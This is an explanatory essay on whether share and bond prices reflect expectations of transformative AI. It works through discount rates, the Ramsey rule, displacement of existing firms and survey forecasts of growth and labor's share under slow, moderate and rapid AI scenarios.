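# AI scenarios and the stock market: what professional forecasters predict, and whether markets price transformative AI

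## What does it mean for a market to price transformative AI?

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern what the technology will be able to do. But anyone who buys shares in a chipmaker or lends to the US government for thirty years is betting on what the economy will look like when the payments arrive. Economists therefore study share and bond prices for evidence of what investors believe about AI, while forecasters try to predict how share prices would move if AI advanced slowly or quickly. Both kinds of work raise the question of whether today's prices already account for the chance that AI will transform the economy.

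The evidence seems mixed. Investors value the leading AI companies in trillions of dollars. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion. Yet the 32 economists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), a quarterly poll by a regional branch of the US central bank, expect the economy to grow by 2.1% to 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029, roughly its usual rate. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, summarized the next edition's similar forecasts as continued growth with a low probability of contraction.

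Have investors seen something that the forecasters have missed? Possibly, but the two facts can also both hold without anyone being wrong.

### What shares and bonds pay

A share is part-ownership of a company. Shareholders receive whatever the company pays out of its profits, mostly as dividends, after it has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes, and no amount is promised. A bond is a tradable loan to a government or company, which promises set payments on set dates. The holder of an ordinary bond receives only those payments, even if AI makes the borrower ten times richer.

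Both kinds of payment lie in the future, and investors will not pay $100 today for $100 in ten years. An investor who wants a return of 4% a year will pay $100 divided by 1.04 ten times over, or about $68. One who wants 7% will pay about $51. For a payment thirty years away the same two investors would offer $31 and $13. The annual rate at which investors mark down future payments in this way is the discount rate, and the price of any share or bond is the sum of its marked-down payments:

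P = E[D₁]/(1+r) + E[D₂]/(1+r)² + E[D₃]/(1+r)³ + …

Here P is the price, D₁ and D₂ are the payments in the first and second years, and r is the discount rate. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the price falls below this sum, investors willing to accept a return of r will buy until the price rises to match it.

Part of r is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5% while prices rise by 3% can buy only about 2% more goods at the end of the year. Expected inflation is hard to measure, so economists often use bonds whose payments rise with inflation, such as the US government's TIPS. The yield on such a bond, meaning the annual return implied by its price, is a real interest rate. For example, a bond that costs $80 and pays $100 in ten years yields about 2.3% a year. Chow,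 Halperin and Mazlish relied on inflation-linked bonds for this reason in their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, but acknowledged that the yields also depend on how easily the bonds trade and on the risks of holding them.

The rest of a share's r is the equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds. They require it because shares tend to do worst in bad times, when people can least afford the loss. With a real interest rate of 2% and an equity premium of 5%, investors would discount a company's dividends at 7% a year. A change in the real interest rate therefore affects the price of every share, including shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI.

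Finance theorists use a more general formula that treats time and risk together. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) give the value of a payment Y as E[M × Y], where M, the "stochastic discount factor", measures what an extra dollar is worth to investors in each possible future. A dollar is worth more in a future where they are poor than in one where they are rich. A safe bond has a fixed Y, so its price moves only when M does. A share price can also move because investors have changed their minds about the company's profits, and nobody can separate the two causes from the price alone. Andrews and Farboodi chose to study government bonds rather than AI shares for that reason.

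### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The term dates to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used it for technology at least as consequential as the industrial or agricultural revolution, whether or not it could match every human ability. That definition is too loose to compare with a price, so authors who work with market data set specific thresholds, which vary from author to author.

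Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, distinguish two kinds of transformative AI. "Aligned" AI does what people want and pushes growth of the world economy above 30% a year, a pace at which output doubles in under three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5% growth. "Unaligned" AI, in their definition, causes human extinction. They mention an alternative threshold, AI that can do all the cognitive tasks that humans do, but set it aside because they think such AI would plausibly produce very fast growth anyway. Andrews and Farboodi set no numerical threshold. They define AI as transformative if it has a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through what people consume or through the risk to human survival.

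The claim that markets do not expect transformative AI may be true under one definition and false under another. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. This scenario comes close to defining transformative AI by automation, but the median economist, told to assume it, still expected growth of only about 3.5% a year. On that view, machines could outdo people at most kinds of work while growth stayed far below the 30% threshold.

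### Profits, growth and survival

Someone who says that the market "believes in AI" may mean that investors expect AI companies to earn a lot, that they expect the whole economy to grow much faster, or that they think humanity may not survive. Investors can hold any of these beliefs without the others, and each affects prices differently.

Valuations in the trillions for AI companies are compatible with forecasts of ordinary economic growth. To use invented numbers, suppose that AI companies come to earn $600 billion a year and that investors pay twenty times annual earnings for them, which makes them worth $12 trillion. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, their profits equal 2% of output. If all of that money comes out of other companies' profits and workers' wages, total output need not grow any faster than before. Andrews and Farboodi likewise distinguish belief in AI's transformative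 potential from belief in profit opportunities that may never bring wide or lasting prosperity.

Expectations of much faster economic growth push up real interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. But AI companies may not do well even if growth is much faster, since competition between them could pass most of the gains on to their customers.

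The prospect of extinction also weakens the motive to save, because nobody would be left to spend the savings. In standard models, real interest rates should therefore rise whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, and Chow and his co-authors build their whole approach on this prediction. AI companies' share prices do not reveal fears of extinction because, as they point out, a high share price for a chipmaker can only reflect hopes for AI that goes well. Comparing the prices of different assets does not reveal those fears either. If investors come to see a 5% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, and nothing else changes, a claim worth $100 falls to $95 and a claim worth $1,000 falls to $950, so the ratio between them stays the same.

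### The efficient market hypothesis

These beliefs can be inferred from prices only if investors have acted on what they know. The efficient market hypothesis claims that they have. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) gives a short version of the hypothesis, which is that prices reflect all available information. This happens through competition. A trader who learns that a share is too cheap buys it, and the buying raises the price until the advantage is gone.

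Economists distinguish three forms of the hypothesis according to what they count as available.

- **Weak form:** prices reflect everything in the record of past prices and trading, so that no study of Nvidia's chart gives a dependable way to beat the market.
- **Semi-strong form:** prices reflect all public information, which includes company accounts, published AI test results and the surveys of forecasters quoted above.
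- **Strong form:** prices reflect private information too, such as what the staff of an AI company know about a model that it has not released.

Few economists would defend the strong form literally, because insiders who trade on secrets can make money. The argument over transformative AI is mostly about the semi-strong form, because the case for expecting such AI soon rests largely on published research that any fund manager can read. Chow and colleagues take the hypothesis as a reasonable starting point. Long-term real interest rates were low when they wrote, so they argue that either transformative AI was not close or the market was badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

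Even under the strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, prices can look wrong in hindsight, as long as nobody could have reliably spotted the error using the information in question. Testing the hypothesis also requires a theory of what prices would be if investors expected transformative AI, and if actual prices don't match, the theory may be wrong. Weinberger adds that efficiency may depend on a trader's computing power, since a market can appear efficient to a trader with little of it and still contain patterns that a better-equipped trader can use.

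"The market" is also shorthand for many investors who disagree. The price falls somewhere among their views, and richer investors have more influence on it. Chow and colleagues describe the price as a wealth-weighted average of those views, though they acknowledge that this is crude.

### Priced in is not the same as predicted

An event is priced in when today's price already reflects it, weighted by how likely investors think it is. Consider a share that will make a single payment next year, of $100 if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and $1,000 if it transforms the economy. Investors put the chance of transformation at 5%. Leaving discounting aside, the share is worth

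0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $145.

The possibility of transformation has added 45% to the price, although every investor thinks it probably won't happen. A buyer who pays $145 has a 95% chance of getting back only $100, a loss of almost a third, but that loss would not show that the price was a mistake. If news then raises the probability of transformation from 5% to 10%, the price rises to $190, a gain of 31%, even though transformation is still unlikely.

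Inferring investors' beliefs from the price is harder, because a small chance of an enormous change can produce the same price as a good chance of a modest one. A price of $145 would also make sense if investors saw an even chance of $190 and no chance of $1,000, or if they were certain of $145.

The factor M accounts for the fact that an extra dollar matters less to its owner if AI has made everybody rich. If investors value a dollar in that future half as much as a dollar in the ordinary future, the share is worth $95 plus $25, or $120. Someone who ignored this adjustment would conclude that investors saw about a 2% chance of transformation, when they believed it was 5%. Prices can therefore understate the probability of very good outcomes even when investors make no mistake.

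### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Forecasters face the same problem of combining possible futures. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event or scenario occurs: growth will be 6% a year if AI progress is rapid. An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including the chance of each scenario. If the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap, one rule joins the two kinds:

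E[X] = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × E[X given scenario]

where X is the quantity of interest and P(scenario) is the probability of a scenario. A forecaster who gives slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and expects growth of 2%, 3% and 6% respectively, must expect 0.8 + 1.35 + 0.9, or 3.05%, overall. The rule makes it possible to catch a forecaster in a contradiction. An overall forecast of 1.5% could not be right alongside those three, since an average cannot lie below all of its parts. Karger and colleagues ran checks of this general kind, and gave participants a chance to revise when their probabilities did not add up to one or their conditional forecasts clashed with their unconditional ones.

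A conditional forecast differs slightly from an estimate of what AI causes. A world in which AI has advanced rapidly by 2030 is probably also one in which investment held up and no major war cut off the supply of chips. A careful forecaster takes these conditions into account, so some of the extra growth forecast in the rapid scenario may come from them rather than from AI.

The rule holds for means but not for medians, the values that an outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. If a forecaster sees an 85% chance of 2% growth and a 15% chance of 12% growth, the mean is 3.5% and the median is 2%. Raising the chance of 12% growth to 40% lifts the mean to 6%, but the median stays at 2% until that chance reaches 50%.

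The difference between a mean and a median may help explain how trillion-dollar companies can coexist with unexciting growth forecasts. A share price behaves much more like a mean, so a small chance of an enormous payoff can raise it a lot. The forecasts are medians. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the median forecast of its panel, and Karger and colleagues took the median of their participants' own median forecasts. (They averaged the scenario probabilities, so weighting their published growth forecasts by those probabilities need not reproduce their overall figure.) The wider range that Karger and colleagues report also leaves room for a small chance of extreme growth. The 90th percentile of economists' combined forecasts for growth to 2030 is about 4.6%, so a 5% chance of 30% growth would fit within the top 10% of the distribution and add more than a percentage point to the mean.

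## How does an AI scenario turn into a share price?

A forecaster who expects AI to outperform most office workers by 2030 needs several more estimates to predict stock prices. These include how widely businesses will adopt AI, how much output will grow as a result, how much of the extra output will become profit, and how much of that profit will go to companies whose shares investors already own. The forecaster also has to estimate how much investors today will value profits earned in the 2030s.

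The chain amounts to a multiplication. The total value of today's listed companies equals

output × profit share × their part of all profits × price per dollar of profit

where the profit share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of companies and not to workers. To use invented numbers, suppose that over five years AI raises output by 20% and the profit share rises from 15% to 18%, while the part of all profits earned by today's listed companies falls from 50% to 40%. Their profits grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8, or about 15%. If investors still pay the same for each dollar of profit, share prices rise by 15% too. But faster growth can change what investors pay, and in one of the examples below it cuts the figure by a third. Share prices would then end up 23% lower, in an economy a fifth larger.

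### From capability to profit

Companies may be slow to use what AI can do. Wachter and Wachter (2026) point out in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that electrification took roughly forty years to spread from the power industry to factories and services. Delay matters to investors because they discount future profits. At 7% a year, a ten-year delay roughly halves what a profit is worth today.

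Early in 2026 Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI takes over white-collar work within a year or so, and it helped set off a fall in software stocks. *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports the Kent Clark Center's poll of finance experts on whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Anil Kashyap, an economist at the center, objected that the scenario has large organizations responding far faster than is plausible.

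Widespread adoption may still add little to output if some necessary part of the work does not speed up. Princeton's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a set of seminar slides, contrasts a future in which AI reinforces its own progress with one in which "weak links" hold growth back. Suppose a new drug takes five years of research and five years of clinical trials. AI that did the research overnight would only halve the total time, because the trials would still take five years. According to the slides, the two futures may be hard to tell apart for many years.

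Estimates of the effect on output differ widely. Wachter and Wachter use the data-center spending of five large technology companies to calculate how much more productive AI must become for that spending to break even. They get between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra growth in total by 2030, depending on how many further jumps in productivity follow. These figures are only as reliable as the companies' judgment about what to build. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 estimate they cite, started from the tasks that AI can do and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity over ten years.

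Growth in output then has to raise profits. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2009), in *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, put profits and interest payments together at about 15% of US national income on average since 1929. AI could raise that share by replacing workers. In the model of *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI investment shifts income toward the owners of capital. But competition could push the price of AI down toward the cost of running the models, which would leave most of the benefit with customers. Layoffs can also raise profits at first and then reduce them, because people who have lost their wages buy less. Citrini's scenario depends on that reversal.

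There is also a limit to how much profits can grow by taking a larger share of national income. Even if their share rose from 15% to 100%, profits would be less than seven times as large. Any growth beyond that has to come from higher output.

### Who collects the gains

Today's shareholders may miss out on even a large rise in total profits, because it can go to companies that do not exist yet. Gârleanu and colleagues call this displacement. In their model, inventors keep adding new products that partly replace the old ones. Total profits remain a constant share of output but are split among more and more products, so each existing product's profit shrinks toward zero as a share of output. At the level of competition they assume, tripling the number of products raises output by about a quarter and cuts the profit from each old product by more than half.

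Investors who see this coming cannot fully protect themselves, because they cannot buy shares in the companies that will do the displacing before those companies exist. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, in *Winners and Losers*, find a similar problem inside existing companies. Innovators cannot sell claims on ideas they have not had yet, so part of the gain goes to them rather than to shareholders, even those of the company where they work.

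The evidence for displacement is suggestive. Gârleanu and colleagues compared the spending of established US households with total consumption, which includes the spending of newcomers. In years when the established households' spending fell relative to total consumption, shares in fast-growing companies tended to do better than shares in cheaper, slower-growing ones, as the model predicts. The correlation was only 0.27, over about twenty years of data. They published a later version as *Displacement risk and asset returns* (2012). *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kogan, Li and Papanikolaou, 2025) studies individual companies, using texts to measure how closely one company's inventions bear on another's business. A company's profit growth tends to decline over the next seven years when major innovators' recent inventions resemble its own technology, especially if it innovates little itself.

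Investors already worry that AI will displace existing companies. In February 2026 software shares were a third below their recent peak, and IBM fell by 13% in a day. Yet the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was almost exactly where it had ended 2025, according to the Kent Clark Center. An index can stay level despite a good deal of displacement if the companies that gain are also in it.

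The winners may also be companies that the public cannot invest in. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) wrote in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that if investors expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no share index would show it, because OpenAI had no listed shares. Anthropic was also worth hundreds of billions of dollars while it was privately held. Gârleanu and Panageas (2018), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, predict that disruption makes listed shares riskier and draws investors toward alternatives such as private equity (stakes in unlisted companies).

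When a company issues new shares, its existing owners can also gain less than its growth suggests. If it issues 50% more shares to pay for data centers and its profits double, profit per share rises by only a third. Existing owners have not necessarily lost anything, since the company received money for the new shares. But a forecast of total profits, or of the combined value of the stock market, will overstate what they gain.

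Governments may take a large part of the profits too. Chow and his co-authors think it extremely plausible that a state would try to nationalize a private company that had built transformative AI, to spread the benefits. A tax can have a similar effect. If the tax on profits rises from 20% to 60%, shareholders keep 40 cents of each dollar instead of 80, so profits must double to leave them where they were. Companies can also give profits away voluntarily. Under a "windfall clause", an AI developer promises to donate profits above some threshold, and OpenAI at the time capped what its investors could earn.

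### The Ramsey rule

Even if none of this happens and dividends grow in step with the economy, faster growth raises the rate at which investors discount those dividends.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already consume. In the standard formula, its value is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. Someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. People are also impatient, so they discount future satisfaction at a rate of ρ per year.

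Consider someone deciding whether to save one more dollar at a real interest rate r. Saving it means giving up a dollar of consumption now. Next year it brings 1 + r dollars, but by then consumption has grown at the rate g, so each dollar is worth only (1+g)^(−γ) as much as today, and impatience reduces its value further. If saving were worth more than it cost, people would save more, and competition among lenders would drive the interest rate down. If it were worth less, they would save less and the rate would rise. It settles where cost and benefit are equal:

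1 = (1 + r) × (1 + g)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

At low rates this is very close to

r = ρ + γg

which is known as the Ramsey rule. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the threshold that Chow and colleagues set for transformative AI, implies 31%, and their case for reading investors' beliefs from interest rates starts from this relationship.

The rule can fail in several ways. Uncertainty about growth leads people to save as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. A stream of new products might keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become, as Chow and his co-authors acknowledge. The interest rate also depends on how fast consumption grows for the people who own shares and bonds today, and their consumption may grow little if newcomers collect most of the gains from AI. Gârleanu and colleagues find that this displacement of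 existing owners lowers interest rates.

### Why faster growth can lower valuations

If a share will pay a dividend D next year, its dividends grow at a constant rate g forever, and investors discount them at a rate k, its price is

P = D/(1+k) + D(1+g)/(1+k)² + D(1+g)²/(1+k)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1+g)/(1+k). As long as k is larger than g, the terms shrink and add up to

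P = D/(k − g)

This is the constant-growth formula. The discount rate k is the real interest rate plus the equity premium π. Replacing the interest rate with the Ramsey rule gives k = ρ + γg + π, and so

P/D = 1/(ρ + π + (γ − 1)g)

The left side is the price of a share as a multiple of its dividend. With ρ at 1% and π at 3%, it takes these values:

| | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
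| γ = 0.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| γ = 1 | 25 | 25 |
| γ = 2 | 16.7 | 11.1 |

Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the discount rate, because shareholders who expect to be richer value extra future money less. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel, and the ratio is 25 at any growth rate. At γ = 2, three extra percentage points of growth add six to the discount rate, so the ratio falls by a third.

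The share price falls when investors learn of the faster growth. It then rises by 5% a year instead of 2%, and after about fourteen years it is higher than it would otherwise have been. Investors who buy after the fall earn 14% a year, compared with 8% before. The same scenario can therefore justify a forecast of lower share prices in 2030 and higher ones in 2050.

Whether growth raises or lowers valuations depends on γ, and economists disagree about its value. They often discuss its inverse, 1/γ, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Bansal and Yaron (2000), in *Risks for the Long Run*, show that faster expected growth raises the price-dividend ratio only if this elasticity is greater than 1 (a γ below 1). They consider the opposite result counterintuitive, and their model avoids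 it by separating people's willingness to shift spending over time from their dislike of risk, both of which γ represents in the simple formula. Chow and his co-authors state the condition backward in both the essay and their later paper, writing that growth lowers share prices when the elasticity is greater than 1. In the paper, however, they then correctly give 0.1 as an elasticity at which share prices would fall strongly.

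That figure comes from a study of mortgage borrowers and corresponds to a γ of 10. Under the Ramsey rule, a γ of 10 would put the real interest rate at 21% in an economy growing by 2% a year, so the figure is hard to take literally here. Macroeconomists typically use a γ above 1, while specialists in asset prices typically use a γ below 1. Chow and his co-authors compare interest rates with growth forecasts across countries and estimate a γ of about 0.5. With a γ that low, faster growth would raise valuations. But errors in measuring expected growth would bias the estimate downward, and they place little weight on the exact number.

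The equity premium may change as well. Wachter and Wachter set the elasticity at one and assume that after 2030 AI has a 4% chance each year of another large jump in productivity. In the extreme case where AI makes up the whole economy, the equity premium rises from 0.4% to 3.5%, because nobody knows when the jumps will come and shares pay off most when people are already rich. The safe real interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. A claim on all future consumption costs 49.5 times current consumption in all their scenarios, because higher expected growth exactly offsets the higher discount rate.

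In the simple formula, a risk of extinction lowers valuations the same way extra impatience does. A 1% chance of extinction each year raises ρ from 1% to 2%, which at γ = 1 lowers the price-dividend ratio from 25 to 20.

### When payouts outgrow the economy

So far dividends have grown at the same rate as consumption. If they grow at a different rate d, the formula becomes

P/D = 1/(ρ + π + γg − d)

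and a company can gain from an AI boom that hurts the market as a whole. Take γ = 2 and consumption growth of 5%. A company whose dividends also grow by 5% a year sells for 11.1 times its dividend. At 8% the ratio is back to 16.7, where it stood before the boom, and at 10% it is 25. In general, valuations hold up only if dividend growth increases by γ times as much as consumption growth does.

No company's dividends can grow faster than the economy forever. Dividends that start at 5% of national output and grow three percentage points a year faster than the economy would equal all national output after about a century. But even a decade or two of such growth can add a lot to a company's share price.

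Uncertainty about a company's growth can raise its share price too. If investors discount dividends at 8% and expect them to grow by 4% a year, the constant-growth formula gives a price of 25 times the dividend. If they see equal chances of 2% and 6% growth, the possible prices are 16.7 and 50 times the dividend, which average 33.3, although expected growth is still 4%. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026) make a related argument in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*, comparing AI shares to options. A wider range of possible futures increases the potential gain, but shareholders can never lose more than they paid.

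AI shares may be worth still more if AI makes most investors poorer. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) considers a sudden event that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, leaving that investor 25% worse off. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy in the same event, so their shares work like insurance, paying out when investors most need the money. If the event has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares would sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If the event also carries a 20% risk of extinction, the gap narrows, with AI shares at 20.5 times dividends and other shares at 12.0.

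Chen had AI agents write most of the paper, and warns in the preface that one proposition, about when investors would want to block AI development, is wrong. The price calculations do not depend on that proposition, but they use invented values for the size of the shock and investors' dislike of risk. The paper shows that a modest risk could double the relative price of AI shares, but does not establish whether this has happened.

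### Can share prices show when AI will arrive?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish conclude from problems like these that reading AI timelines from share prices is futile. Above all, they stress the possibility of extinction, which share prices cannot reveal. If AI goes well, the profits may go to states, customers or unlisted companies. Even if listed companies collect them, higher interest rates may reduce their value today. Investors who became convinced that transformative AI was close might therefore push the stock market up or down, so an observer could not infer their beliefs from the index alone. The three economists therefore prefer to use real interest rates.

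The essay had cited a tweet about chipmakers by Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, as an example of the mistake. Barnett replied that he weakly agreed with nearly all of the essay's arguments but thought its conclusion was overstated. He argued that the relevant measure was chipmakers' share prices relative to other shares, and that chipmakers would probably earn more than the average company if investors came to expect explosive growth. Most chipmakers are also listed, he added, and private competitors would struggle to replace them. He pointed out that Nvidia's shares had risen about 161% in the year or less since his tweet.

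The formula supports him on discount rates. Suppose again that γ is 2 and that growth rises from 2% to 5%, while a chipmaker's dividend growth rises from 2% to 10%. The market as a whole falls by a third, from 16.7 to 11.1 times dividends, which looks like bad news about growth. But the chipmaker rises from 16.7 to 25 times dividends, more than twice the market's new multiple. A change in the interest rate affects both prices, so comparing them removes much of its influence.

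The other difficulties remain even with this comparison. Chipmakers' profits can rise either because AI is about to transform the economy or because many companies want to run chatbots. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay observed that Nvidia was worth $400 billion, but that nobody knew what it would have been worth if investors had ruled out human-level AI. Nvidia's value has since grown into the trillions, yet the professional forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's survey still expect ordinary economic growth.

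More recent data on relative prices have the same limitation. Yale University's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens* (2026) describes research based on records of customers' AI use, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Shares in the companies most exposed to AI returned about 0.64% a week more than those in the least exposed, a gap that would compound to 39% over a year. The gap need not mean that investors expect faster growth overall.

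Barnett accepted that chip shares and interest rates might both be unreliable measures. He objected only to treating interest rates as the one measure that works.

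## What do forecasters expect of the economy if AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid?

Predicting share prices under an AI scenario requires forecasting how much the economy will produce and how workers and owners will divide that output. Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of both in the survey that supplied some of the growth figures above. They ran it from October 2025 to February 2026 with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Most expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate.

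### Who took part

Karger and colleagues looked for economists who had written papers on AI, growth and technology, had spoken at conferences on the economics of AI, or worked in the top 100 economics departments. They also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two from that group reached the final sample. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers from American think tanks.

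The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, while members of the public received $30 or $40 in total. The best explanations won prizes of up to $500, but nobody earned more for an accurate forecast.

Participants could revise an overall forecast that fell outside the range of their three scenario forecasts. If it was still outside the range, the researchers dropped their answers to that question. The economists who took part were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, and 26% had more than twenty years' experience, compared with 57% of the invited group. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to experienced and North American participants. This lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5% and left their overall forecast at 2.5%.

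Reweighting cannot correct for people who declined because of their views on AI. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) finished the survey. Among industry professionals, 30 of roughly 2,200 invited took part. Peter McCluskey, who participated as a superforecaster, wonders in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), on his blog Bayesian Investor, whether those 30 were the ones who expected the least from AI. That may be true, but such selection is a less convincing explanation for the survey's main result, because 38 of the 54 invited superforecasters finished and their growth forecasts closely resemble the economists'.

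### Three levels of AI progress

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. A capability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratory work that quickly improves solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
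| Software | Handles half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize standard |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

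On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, with probabilities of 45.0%, 42.4% and 12.6%. AI experts put the rapid scenario at 16.1% and the public at 18.1%.

For these figures, participants imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matched the world, and estimated how likely each scenario was to be the most popular choice. The figures are therefore not the probabilities that AI will do everything in a given column. For example, if AI could outperform every office worker but robots were still clumsy, the panel might choose either "moderate" or "rapid".

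The question also told participants that an earlier group of experts had expected about 22% of such a panel to choose "rapid". An expected share of the vote is different from a probability. Someone who is certain that the panel will split 20% slow, 60% moderate and 20% rapid expects "rapid" to get a fifth of the votes but sees no chance that it will win. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the earlier group's answers as probabilities, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

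### Growth close to its usual rate

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth after inflation. The ranges in parentheses run from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast. "To 2030" and "to 2050" each mean the five years ending at the start of that year.

| | To 2030, overall | To 2030, rapid | To 2050, overall | To 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
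| Economists | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |

The public's medians were similar: 2.4% to 2030 and 2.8% to 2050 overall, and 3.5% and 4.5% in the rapid scenario.

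The economists' overall forecast is for growth of 2.5% a year to 2030. Karger and colleagues compared this with nine official and private forecasts, eight of which were lower, at between 1.9% and 2.1%. Even for the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth not far from that of 1951 to 1973, when the US economy grew by about 4.1% a year. But small differences in growth add up, and the researchers calculate that the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast.

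For the slow and moderate scenarios, economists expected growth of 2.0% and 2.6% to 2030. Weighting all three forecasts by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%

which matches the overall forecast, although the rule need not hold exactly for medians. By these figures, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the growth forecast by less than one percentage point.

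The most common explanation was that people would adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity, cars and personal computers. Participants had read in the survey instructions that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. They also forecast the share of working hours in which Americans would use generative AI. The estimate for 2024 was about 3%. For 2030, the median economist expected 10% overall and 24% in the rapid scenario. About three-quarters of working hours in that scenario would therefore involve no generative AI, even though AI could outperform people at most tasks.

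Other economists mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars, an aging population and falling immigration. Many also expected fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. This decline helps explain why economists expected output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in that scenario but total output to grow by only 3.5%.

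The periods covered by the forecasts could also miss much of an AI boom. Growth "to 2030" ends at the start of that year, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of it, so the 3.3% forecast covers a period when AI is still approaching the rapid scenario's level. The later forecast covers only 2045 to 2049, when a boom might already be over. One economist wrote that if businesses finished adopting AI by 2045, growth in the next five years could be much lower than during the adoption phase. A question about the size of the economy in 2050 would have captured the effect of a boom at any time before then.

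### How workers and owners divide the gains

In 2025 about 55.5% of the output of US businesses outside farming went to workers as pay and benefits. These are the median economist's forecasts of that share, along with the share of national wealth that the richest 10% of households will own, which was 71.2% in 2023:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share, 2030 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% |
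| Labor's share, 2050 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Richest tenth's wealth, 2030 | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Richest tenth's wealth, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

AI experts expected labor's share to fall to 40% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

Combining the medians gives a rough estimate that, by the start of 2030, rapid progress would make owners' total income about 9% higher than in the overall forecast. Five years of growth at 3.3% instead of 2.5% would make output about 4% larger, and owners would receive 48.0% of it instead of 45.7%, a share 5% larger. More than half of the gain would therefore come from their larger share. Profits might rise by more or less than 9%, because the part of output that does not go to workers also covers interest, rent and the replacement of worn-out equipment.

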